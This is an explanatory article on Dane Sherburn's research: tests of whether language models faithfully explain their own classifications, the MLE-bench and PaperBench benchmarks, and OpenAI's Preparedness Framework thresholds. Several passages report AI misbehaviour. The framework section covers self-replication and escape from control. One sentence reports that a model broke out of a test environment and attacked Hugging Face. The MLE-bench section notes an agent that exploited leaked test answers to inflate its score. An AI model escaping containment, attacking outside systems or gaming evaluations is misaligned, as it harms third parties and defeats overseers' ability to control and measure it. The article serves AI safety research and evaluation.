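# Dane Sherburn: language models' explanations of themselves, and tests of AI research ability

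## Who Dane Sherburn is and what the work set out to measure

Dane Sherburn is a research engineer who has studied language models and built tests of what they can do. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives; OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on one. Sherburn's public work includes a 2024 paper with Bilal Chughtai and Owain Evans on whether language models can explain their own classifications. It also includes two tests Sherburn helped build for OpenAI: MLE-bench, on machine learning engineering, and PaperBench, on reproducing AI research.

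Developers train a language model on examples instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they only find out afterwards, sometimes long afterwards, what it does and what it could do. Sherburn has tried two ways of finding out. One is to ask the model why it gave an answer and then check whether the explanation is true. The other is to give it a job and grade the work.

### Career and authorship

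Sherburn's personal web page lists a master's degree in mathematics and computer science from Imperial College London, then a place in the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS). MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Sherburn wrote the paper with Chughtai and Evans while in the programme.

The remaining entries on the list are two contracts at OpenAI, first with the Policy team and then with the Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Sherburn also contributed to the system cards, the safety documents published with models, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. The page is undated but mentions a conference acceptance from 2025, so it dates from 2025 or later. Sherburn describes the OpenAI work in the past tense and lists no later job,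 so Sherburn's current position is unclear.

Sherburn is first author of the 2024 paper, one of seven equal contributors to MLE-bench, and an equal contributor to PaperBench. Equal credit does not show who designed which part, so the choices behind either benchmark can only be attributed to the group. The statements about the dangers of AI in the benchmark papers and OpenAI's policies are also joint or corporate. Sherburn's page describes the tests without giving a personal view of how dangerous AI is.

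### Prompts, agents and benchmarks

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model. A few-shot prompt includes several solved examples before the case the model must solve, such as four film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a fifth with no label. The model picks up the pattern from the prompt alone, without any change to its internal settings. In finetuning, developers change those settings by training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. The 2024 paper uses both methods.

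MLE-bench and PaperBench test agents, which are language models that use tools to work in steps. For example, an agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The model itself only produces text, so other software, called the scaffold, runs the code and returns the output. The scaffold also gives the model its tools, prompts it repeatedly and manages its attempts. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so an agent's score measures the model and scaffold together.

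A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI systems. The fixed set makes the comparison fair, but it is also a weakness. Once the tasks are public, copies of them and their solutions can end up in the text developers use to train the next model. This can inflate the model's scores, a problem researchers call contamination.

### The earlier tests

Sherburn worked for the Policy team on a project called Dangerous Capability Evaluations, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned in a US Senate hearing. One of its tests, MakeMeSay, measures whether a model can manipulate a person without the person noticing. Another, Human-Relative MLAgentBench, measures how well a model does AI research and development compared with humans. Sherburn was second author on three more tests, MakeMePay, Bugged Tools and Twenty Questions, and built one that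 OpenAI never made public.

SWE-bench Verified came later, out of the Preparedness work, and became far more widely used. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up portion of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Some of the older benchmark's tasks were impossible to solve, so people checked the tasks and kept the sound ones. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the set has 500 tasks, each taken from a real fault report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change the project's code to resolve the issue, and automatic tests check whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) tied the benchmark directly to the company's safety policy, because the ability to complete software tasks without help was a main part of one of the policy's risk levels.

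In February 2026, eighteen months after the launch of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it no longer relies on the benchmark, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its reasons were contamination and faulty tests. The Chinese edition of the statement, OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), gives figures for the tests. Top scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. Its staff examined the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. These faulty tasks made up about 16% of the whole benchmark, while the top score was only 19 points short of perfect. The original human checks had missed the faults.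 Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Why a company tests for automated AI research

Fixing software faults is useful in itself, but OpenAI was interested in the skill because it might help models do AI research, which consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results. A model that did this well could help build a better model, which could then do the research even better.

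In 2023 OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its policy for testing its models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. OpenAI warned in it that a model able to conduct AI research with full autonomy could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of self-improvement, and that the gains might come faster than people could anticipate or respond to them. By 2025 OpenAI was describing the problem more practically, saying that its testing and oversight take time, and that if new abilities arrive much faster than before, the checks that worked at the old pace may miss new risks, including the risk of losing control of the system.

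OpenAI was less sure how far such a cycle would run. In its 2023 document, it allowed that a model could speed up research considerably yet bring only bounded improvements, and that limited access to computing power would continue to hold research back. There is a case for testing despite this doubt. If the acceleration is modest, OpenAI will have spent some effort on measurement, but if it is large, the company will need security and safety work that takes a long time, so a warning is valuable only if it comes early.

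### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's 2023 policy covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". Model autonomy included research ability, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive outside the company's control. Each kind of risk had four levels, and OpenAI's rules depended on the level that remained after safeguards were in place.

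| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions on explicit instruction | Release it |
| Medium | Carry out varied chains of actions and obtain resources, such as a rented server; or, with a basic scaffold, complete well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial codebase | Release it |
| High | Complete open-ended, new machine learning tasks in a working company codebase, as a significant step towards self-improvement | Develop it further, without releasing it |
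| Critical | Survive and copy itself at a profit with minimal instruction; or escape past current security; or do AI research with full autonomy | Neither |

These levels explain Sherburn's assignment, which was to design tests for medium and high risk in model autonomy. OpenAI's example of the High level was a change to its own code that trains a new model to edit code better, using the company's internal tools. Its example of the Critical level was a model that finds and confirms, unaided, a way to get the same result with half the computing power. MLE-bench and PaperBench are attempts to build tasks like these from public material.

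OpenAI then changed the definitions in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. It dropped the Low and Medium levels and split model autonomy into three parts. Two of them, acting alone over long periods and self-replication, became subjects for further research because OpenAI considered its account of how they would lead to harm still immature. The third, "AI self-improvement", became one of three categories that OpenAI tracks closely, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI also removed persuasion, the area closest to MakeMeSay, from the framework and said it would handle that risk through its rules on model behaviour and its investigations of misuse.

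A model now reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps the company as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten security to prevent theft of the model. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, shown by either an early sign or a late one. The early sign is an agent that surpasses human research scientists. The late sign is an improvement of one model generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), at a pace the company can sustain for several months. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

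The change affects how to interpret a benchmark score. The 2023 definition of High concerned a type of task that a benchmark can include. The 2025 definition concerns a model's effect on the output of a few hundred or thousand particular people, which no set of tasks measures directly. OpenAI therefore treats its tests as indicators that a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, makes recommendations on safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

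*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical threshold is too permissive, that nobody can measure its indicators, and that it includes an escape clause. OpenAI's own numbers give some support to the first complaint. If a new generation arrived every four weeks, three months of sustained progress would produce about three generations of models before the late sign was complete. The early sign should appear sooner, but the definition includes no test for it.

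The post's remedy is to halt development when an independent body judges that models have reached a "time horizon" of two months. This measure, from the research nonprofit METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Using it would replace a judgement with a number. It would also require tasks that take a skilled person months, which are slow and expensive to build and time.

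### The framework in 2026

OpenAI has since applied a Critical rating for the first time, in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. In response, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Shortly before the announcement, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

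By August 18, OpenAI had reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It said monitoring took roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* and released the model two days later with further safeguards, which it described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

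A Critical rating slowed OpenAI down and made it spend heavily on protection, and the release came less than four weeks after the first warning. Outside testers took part, but OpenAI wrote the standard for adequate safeguards and decided that it had met that standard. The same would hold for a Critical rating in self-improvement.

Accounts differed that summer over who does this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties among existing teams, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told Constantin that the team remained, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI has also advertised a post on the Preparedness team solely for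 self-improvement, titled *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, now that models were reaching levels the company had only imagined in 2023. The September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version, and the announcements from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a new version.

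## Can language models explain their own classifications?

The easiest way to find out why a language model gave an answer is to ask it, but the model has trained on many explanations and can write another in the same style, whether or not it is true. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, measured how often such explanations are true, using rules simple enough for anyone to check.

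### Faithful, plausible and introspective explanations

Sherburn and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide range of unseen inputs, both ordinary and unusual. Suppose a model sorts short strings of words into two groups, and its explanation is that one group is for strings containing "lizard". A researcher can give the model a few hundred new strings and count how many it sorts according to that rule. This test doesn't require examining the model's internal workings, and the definition doesn't cover them.

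An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, and still be false. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models to edit a text to change their own decision about it, then checked whether the decision changed. Larger models succeeded more often. When the researchers guided the models with rationales in the prompt, the edits looked better, because they were smaller and closer to the evidence people would pick out, but they changed the decision less often.

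An introspective explanation draws on the model's own internal states, much as a person's report of a headache does. A faithful explanation does not have to be introspective, since someone who watched the sorting could also name the lizard rule. The 2024 experiments test for faithfulness, and much of the work since then has tried to find out whether introspection plays any part in it.

### The ArticulateRules dataset

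The dataset, ArticulateRules, contains 29 types of rule, such as "contains the word W", "repeats the word W and contains a digit" and "words are in reverse alphabetical order". A program fills in the word and generates strings of five lower-case words or digits, each labelled True or False. Under the rule "contains the word 'lizard'", the string "pig dog 4 cat lizard" is True and "song rome rain snow paris" is False. The model receives a few-shot prompt with dozens of labelled strings and a note that the pattern is simple and explainable in plain English, and must then label a new string.

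Ordinary strings are not enough to identify the rule. If "lizard" appears only in lower case, the examples cannot show whether "LIZARD" counts. Sherburn and colleagues therefore wrote 15 kinds of alteration, which change a word's case, misspell it, split it with a space, translate it, or replace the whole string with an instruction to label it True. A string altered in a way that the prompt's examples do not include is an out-of-distribution input. A model that also labels these inputs correctly is probably following something close to the intended rule. It is impossible to be certain, because the model might be using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", which nobody would notice without testing that nonsense word.

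After labelling the examples, the model must state the rule, a step called articulation. In the multiple-choice version, it picks between two statements, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" and "starts with the word 'lizard'", only one of which fits the examples. In the free-text version, it writes the rule itself. GPT-4 graded much of the free text, after agreeing with human graders about 95% of the time on a trial set. An answer that differed from the intended rule could still count as correct if it described the model's behaviour, but Sherburn and colleagues found no such answers among the hundreds they read.

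### Learning the rule from the prompt

The first experiment involved no further training. Sherburn and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 64 labelled strings per prompt, picked the three rule types that each model classified best, and collected 96 free-text answers from each. The table lists the models by size and gives their average accuracy on those three types.

| Model | Labels, ordinary inputs | Labels, out-of-distribution inputs | Multiple choice | Free text |
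|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.8% | 82.2% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Babbage | 91.7% | 72.6% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Curie | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 50%, every model except GPT-4 performed at chance. In free text, Curie got one answer right, GPT-3 got seven and GPT-4 got 69.

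The 72% is the share of correct answers on only GPT-4's three best rule types, so it gives no estimate for the other 26, although the paper's conclusion describes GPT-4 as failing on around 30% of rules. The three types could also differ from model to model. The smallest models mislabelled roughly a fifth to a quarter of the out-of-distribution inputs, so the intended rule was a poor description of their behaviour. GPT-3's results are more informative because it labelled about 90% of those inputs correctly but could state the rule only 7% of the time.

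### Finetuning GPT-3

Sherburn and colleagues then tried to build a model whose classification rule they could be more certain of. Before finetuning, GPT-3 exceeded 90% accuracy on ordinary inputs for only five of the 29 rule types. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and including worked reasoning did not help much. Finetuning on 300 labelling problems raised the count to 20. They continued with ten of these types and finetuned GPT-3 again on 500 problems with altered inputs. It then scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered inputs for all ten.

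When they asked this model for the rule in free text, it got none right in 200 attempts.

Sherburn and colleagues then finetuned the model on 500 correct explanations from nine of the ten rule types, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each type. They did the same with multiple-choice questions, but held out two types at a time so that the model could not find the answer by elimination. In the table, W and V stand for particular words.

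| Rule type | Multiple choice, before training on such questions | Multiple choice, after | Free text, after training on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W and V in sorted order | 81.1% | 49.6% | 40% |
| Contains W and a digit | 68.2% | 76.0% | 15% |
| Contains W | 59.7% | 95.2% | 5% |
| Contains W at least k times | 77.3% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Contains W and V | 83.7% | 94.6% | 0% |
| Repeats W and contains V | 64.5% | 85.8% | 0% |
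| Does not contain W | 16.5% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Starts with W | 32.4% | 74.1% | 0% |
| Does not start with W | 8.3% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Ends with W | 44.2% | 57.2% | 0% |

Training helped a good deal with multiple choice but hardly at all with free text. Neither paraphrasing the training explanations for variety nor adding worked reasoning made a significant difference.

On the multiple-choice test for the rule "does not start with W", GPT-3 scored 8%, while guessing would score about 50%, so something was steering it to the wrong option. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model might pick whichever statement most resembles the inputs, and a bias of that sort could explain the low scores on both negative rules. How easy a rule was also depended on the format. The sorted-order rule had the best free-text score but, after training, the worst multiple-choice score.

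The wrong free-text answers often named the right word but gave the wrong rule. When the rule was "contains the word 'broke'", the model wrote that "broke" was in position 4 and was not capitalised. When the rule was "does not contain the word 'suffix'", it wrote that the input did contain "suffix", plus a word starting with "s". Other answers were nearly right, such as "repeats the word 'bat'" for a rule that required "bat" at least three times.

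Sherburn and colleagues guess at the cause, but did not test it. Finetuning may have only added a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the model's final internal values that determines whether the model answers True or False. The rest of the network would then contain no description of the rule for the model to put into words.

### Guessing the rule from the examples

GPT-4's success is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. The strings in the free-text prompt are labelled by the rule, not by GPT-4, so a model can infer the rule from them without examining itself. Because GPT-4 follows the same rule when it labels new strings, the rule it states will also describe its own behaviour. Sherburn and colleagues found that 16 examples were enough for a person to work out every rule. They call a high score necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation, and accept that their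 method cannot distinguish introspection from a likely continuation of the prompt.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can infer a classification criterion from labelled texts alone. One model labels texts by a written criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees the texts and labels, but not the first model's instructions, and writes down the criterion it infers. The first model then labels new texts by the inferred criterion, and the researchers compare these labels with the ones it gives under the original. They judge the results against how well their best models recover mechanical rules much like Sherburn's, such as "contains at least one question mark".

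Of 1,270 criteria, 321 already reached that standard, and results on another 884 were still improving as models became more capable. Only 65 levelled off below it, and these tended to involve identity and social group, such as a writer's comic voice. Because no model in this design reports on itself, the results show that an outsider with only the labels can recover many criteria. A model that correctly states such a criterion for its own labels has therefore not shown special access to itself. A harder version of ArticulateRules could use criteria that outsiders fail to recover, and the 65 would be a reasonable place to start.

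### Why GPT-3 may have failed

GPT-3's failure does not show that language models in general are unable to explain themselves. The explanations it was trained on covered only nine rule types at a time, and Sherburn and colleagues write that they may not have tried hard enough. GPT-3 was also a base model, which OpenAI had trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Sherburn and colleagues think instruction training may account for part of GPT-4's lead. They finished most of the work by June 2023, when GPT-3 was the largest model they could finetune. Later studies of self-explanation use other tasks, so they don't provide a newer ArticulateRules score to compare with GPT-4's.

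The 0% is also hard to interpret because the finetuned model may not have been following the rules. Sherburn and colleagues checked this by leaving one kind of alteration out of the training and then testing on it, aiming for at least 90% accuracy. The model reached this on all ten rule types when the missing alteration was an inserted instruction, on six when it was inserted spaces, and on only three when it was Markdown styling, such as asterisks around a word. So it had partly learned the alterations one by one. If a model follows something messier than "contains 'lizard'", no short explanation of its classifications would be true. This does not make GPT-3's answers correct, though, because they did not fit the examples in the prompt either.

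### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

ArticulateRules does not compare the model with an outside observer. Binder, Chua and colleagues, including Evans, added this comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024). They finetuned Meta's Llama 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character, without writing the answer out first. They then finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so it should have predicted Llama at least as well as Llama did if the examples contained everything there was to learn about Llama. Instead, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o. Extra training data did not close the gap.

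This is decent evidence that a model can have information about itself that an outsider lacks. But knowing the second character of an answer is very different from knowing the reason for it. Binder and colleagues also trained the models to predict whether outside pressure, such as the question "Are you sure?", would change Llama's answer. This is closer to the task in ArticulateRules because it concerns which part of the input determines the output. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama, so Llama no longer had an advantage.

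In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied whether models could learn to explain their internal activity. In one task, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether and how the output changed. They then trained models to predict the result. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got 5% of its own cases exactly right before training and 64.0% afterwards. A Llama model of similar size, trained to predict Qwen's results on the same cases, reached 54.1%. The training used tens of thousands of examples, whereas Sherburn and colleagues had used 500. Qwen's improvement makes it more likely that GPT-3 failed because it had too little training.

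The task most similar to ArticulateRules had a different result. Li and colleagues added a hint to a multiple-choice question and trained models to predict the answer without the hint. Qwen was right about Llama more often than Llama was right about itself (33.1% versus 18.2% of the time). Li and colleagues still count this as a form of privileged access, their term for an advantage in explaining oneself, because each model did better on itself than on the other.

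A broader test in August 2026 found no advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to see which details affected it. Google's Gemma, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to one in 30, so the misleading names were the cause. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size to predict the effects of such edits. They trained each model once on its own behaviour and once on the other's, with 23,944 examples each time. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

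Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models as Li and colleagues and are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may take far more training to appear when the behaviours are varied, because a model first has to learn how the target generally behaves. Both models are small, so the result doesn't show what a much larger one could do.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, have the best evidence that models can explain their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints and similar cues affected its answers, using correct explanations of the original model's behaviour throughout. Training shifted the behaviour slightly, so some of those explanations became outdated. On test cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints,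 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though it had never trained on explanations of the new behaviour.

The effect appeared only when the training also kept the model's answers close to the original ones. With that constraint, Guo and colleagues found that changes to the model's internal activity moved its answers and explanations together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without it. This contrasts with the linear-classifier guess about GPT-3, that the answer comes from a part of the model that the explanation cannot draw on. Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on explanations without such a constraint, so a different method might have drawn better explanations from it. However, when Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar constraint, their model's predictions did not improve.

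In most of these later tests, the model makes a prediction in a fixed form, which is easier than writing out a reason. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations, which is the closest match to the free-text half of ArticulateRules. A large Qwen model improved from 59% to 68% at recognising when a hint had caused its answer, but the small one did not improve. On the more varied behaviours, the written explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

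## MLE-bench: can AI agents do machine learning engineering?

*MLE-bench*, a 2024 paper by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, including Sherburn, tests AI agents on machine learning engineering, which involves preparing data, training models and running experiments. For example, an engineer might receive a large set of labelled tissue images and have to build a program that recognises cancer in new ones.

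MLE-bench tests only machine learning engineering. Before that work starts, somebody has already chosen the problem, gathered the data and decided how to measure success, which researchers often have to do themselves. Even so, OpenAI wanted the benchmark partly as a measure of model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework.

### Seventy-five Kaggle contests

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning contests. An organiser posts a problem and some data, and teams compete to make the best predictions. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished contests, left out the "Community" contests, which Kaggle vets less carefully, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 that had clear descriptions and scoring they could reproduce. These range from fairly simple problems, such as detecting insults in online comments, to problems close to open research, such as finding ink in scans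 of ancient scrolls.

The three complexity levels depend on how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time it takes to train models. Low means under two hours (22 contests), Medium two to ten (38), and High more than ten (15).

Kaggle often keeps the answers to a contest's test data secret even after the contest ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues set aside part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set. They also wrote grading code that runs locally. An agent gets the contest description and the data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU, the kind of chip used to train models. It must submit a file of predictions made by a model it has built, not its own guesses. It can check that the file's format is valid, but it doesn't see its score.

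MLE-bench then works out where that score would have placed on the contest's final leaderboard and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams. With 2,000 teams, the top 10% (200 places) earn at least bronze, and the top 5% (100 places) earn at least silver. Gold goes to the first ten places plus 0.2% of the number of teams, which makes 14 places. In a real contest on telling icebergs from ships, which had 3,330 teams, gold went to the top 16, according to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026). In contests with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% earn at least bronze.

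The headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. This is easy to understand but discards a lot of information. *MLE-World* (2026) cites a contest on recognising cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 teams had perfect scores of 1.0. A submission that scores 0.99996 there does better than most human teams but wins no medal.

### The 2024 results

Chan and colleagues tried several models with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle contests, and tried GPT-4o with two general-purpose scaffolds as well.

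| Model | Scaffold | Valid submission | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 82.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 51.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 27.3% | 3.0% |

GPT-4o won about ten times as many medals with AIDE as with MLAB. One reason is that AIDE keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until time runs out or it has tried a set number of programs, while agents in the other two scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. Agents in all three scaffolds planned badly around their hardware, for instance by running commands that used up the memory and ended the whole run.

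The best agent, o1-preview with AIDE, won medals in 34.3% of its attempts at contests rated Low, 8.8% at Medium and 10.0% at High. It won no medals in object detection or image segmentation, the task of outlining things in pictures.

Giving GPT-4o 100 hours per contest instead of 24 raised its score from 8.7% to 11.8%. Changing the number of GPUs made no clear difference. GPT-4o scored 9.1% with no GPU and 10.2% with two, and the margins of error overlap. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

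### What more attempts add

An agent that fails once may succeed on another try. To measure this, Chan and colleagues use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. They run the agent n times on a contest, count the c runs that win a medal, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and the top is the number of ways to pick k runs that all failed. The fraction is the chance that every picked run failed, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one medal. The 𝔼 denotes the average over all the contests.

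Suppose an agent wins a medal in 3 of 16 runs. With one try, its chance of a medal is 3/16, or about 19%. Of the 12,870 ways to pick eight of the 16 runs, 1,287 include only failures, so with eight tries its chance of at least one medal is 90%.

o1-preview's average success rate across all contests rose from 16.9% with one try to 34.1% with eight. If its chance of success had been 16.9% in every contest, eight tries would have raised the average to about 77%. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain contests, and it failed in many of the others even with eight tries.

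Pass@k also relies on someone being able to tell which attempt is best. Chan and colleagues argue in their conference slides that this is realistic for tasks with an automatic measure of success, because people can run many attempts and keep the best one. But the agent doesn't see its test score, and AIDE sometimes chose the wrong solution, which occasionally made GPT-4o's medal count fall in the 100-hour experiment.

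### Contamination and leaked answers

Because the contests and many winning solutions are public, Chan and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in two ways.

The first test measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each contest. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on, so the researchers measured the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each token in a contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did no better on contests whose pages were more familiar. The researchers then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the contest names and every mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o scored 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

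This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o was not reciting solutions, but the rewriting didn't hide everything. In the one example that Chan and colleagues print, about magnetic interactions between atoms, the new description still names the quantity to predict, "scalar_coupling_constant", which could be enough to identify the contest. They also say their findings might not hold for later models. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of data from a popular Kaggle contest about the Titanic.

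MLE-bench also checked for plain copying, and no medal-winning program was more than 60% similar to any of the top 50 public solutions to the same contest. Reuse of a winner's general strategy is much harder to detect.

Some of the contests include files that give away the answers. In a contest on predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, one data field names the person who gave the pizza. At least three other contests leak test answers in similar ways. An agent can exploit these leaks even if it never saw the contests in training.

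### Are the agents really competing with people?

An agent in 2024 had newer tools than people had in a contest from 2013, and it faced a different test set. To reduce the effect of these differences, Chan and colleagues rated complexity by what an engineer would find difficult today, and they checked that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions scored about as they should on the new test sets. They still describe the comparison with humans as "not apples-to-apples" in their slides.

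Some differences favour people. Kaggle contestants often have weeks or months, and they can usually submit several times a day and see a score on part of the test data. The net effect of all the differences can't be calculated, so a "bronze medal" is best taken as a rough guide to difficulty. It is still a demanding standard, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests by October 2024.

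### Clean data and a clear target

Every MLE-bench task comes with a clear problem, well-documented data and a score to improve. Chan and colleagues accept that real AI research often has none of these, and call for more tests closer to the work of people who train language models. They also write that a model that can solve a large share of MLE-bench could probably do many open-ended machine learning tasks, but they offer no experiment to support this.

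Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *FML-bench* that contests of this kind reward engineering and do little to test work on basic research problems. In their benchmark, agents start with working code for a known method, such as one that learns from unlabelled images, and have to develop a better method. This removes some of the coding, so a good idea is less likely to fail because of a bug. But the problem and the measure of success are still fixed in advance, so FML-bench covers only part of what MLE-bench leaves out.

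### Scores in 2026

Agents now win medals in most of the contests. Huawei's *ScienceFlow* (2026) reproduces the official MLE-bench leaderboard as of August 2026. The top entry, a scaffold called Famou-Agent 2.0 using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had a medal rate of 64.4% across all 75 contests. Another entry, Disarray, had reached 77.8% in February, but its developers acknowledged that their agent used leaked test answers.

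Huawei's own scaffold, also called ScienceFlow, scored 70.2% with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It used up to two GPUs per contest, and Huawei's researchers estimate that it would have scored 63.6% with one. It may be no better than the top of the leaderboard on equal hardware.

Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) report the highest score, in *Praxist*. Their system, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, won medals in 60 of the 75 contests (80.0%). They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.8, and it won 55 medals (73.3%). They used much more powerful GPUs than the standard setup and ran up to eight experiments at once on each contest. They advise against comparing their results with the leaderboard.

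Another reason for caution about the 80.0% is that Li, Murtadha and colleagues report, for each contest, the highest-scoring attempt that passed an integrity check. This makes the figure more like a pass@k score than the result of a single try. The strict check rejected 90,423 attempts, and in nine contests it threw out the previous best attempt along with all the work behind it.

### Better models or better scaffolds?

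Some leaderboard entries share a scaffold or a model, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the scaffold and the model each contribute. The scores below are for the full benchmark, as *ScienceFlow* lists them.

| Kept the same | Changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent scaffold | o1-preview to GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 59.6% | 64.4% |
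| MLEvolve scaffold | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% | 65.3% |
| o1-preview | AIDE to R&D-Agent | 17.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | 43.6% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Leeroo to Famou-Agent 2.0 | 50.7% | 64.4% |

Among the Gemini entries, a better scaffold added 14 to 16 points and a newer model added four or five. But those model upgrades were small. The larger upgrade from o1-preview to GPT-5 added nearly 13 points, even though the GPT-5 agent had half as much time. Developers may also have revised a scaffold between runs without renaming it.

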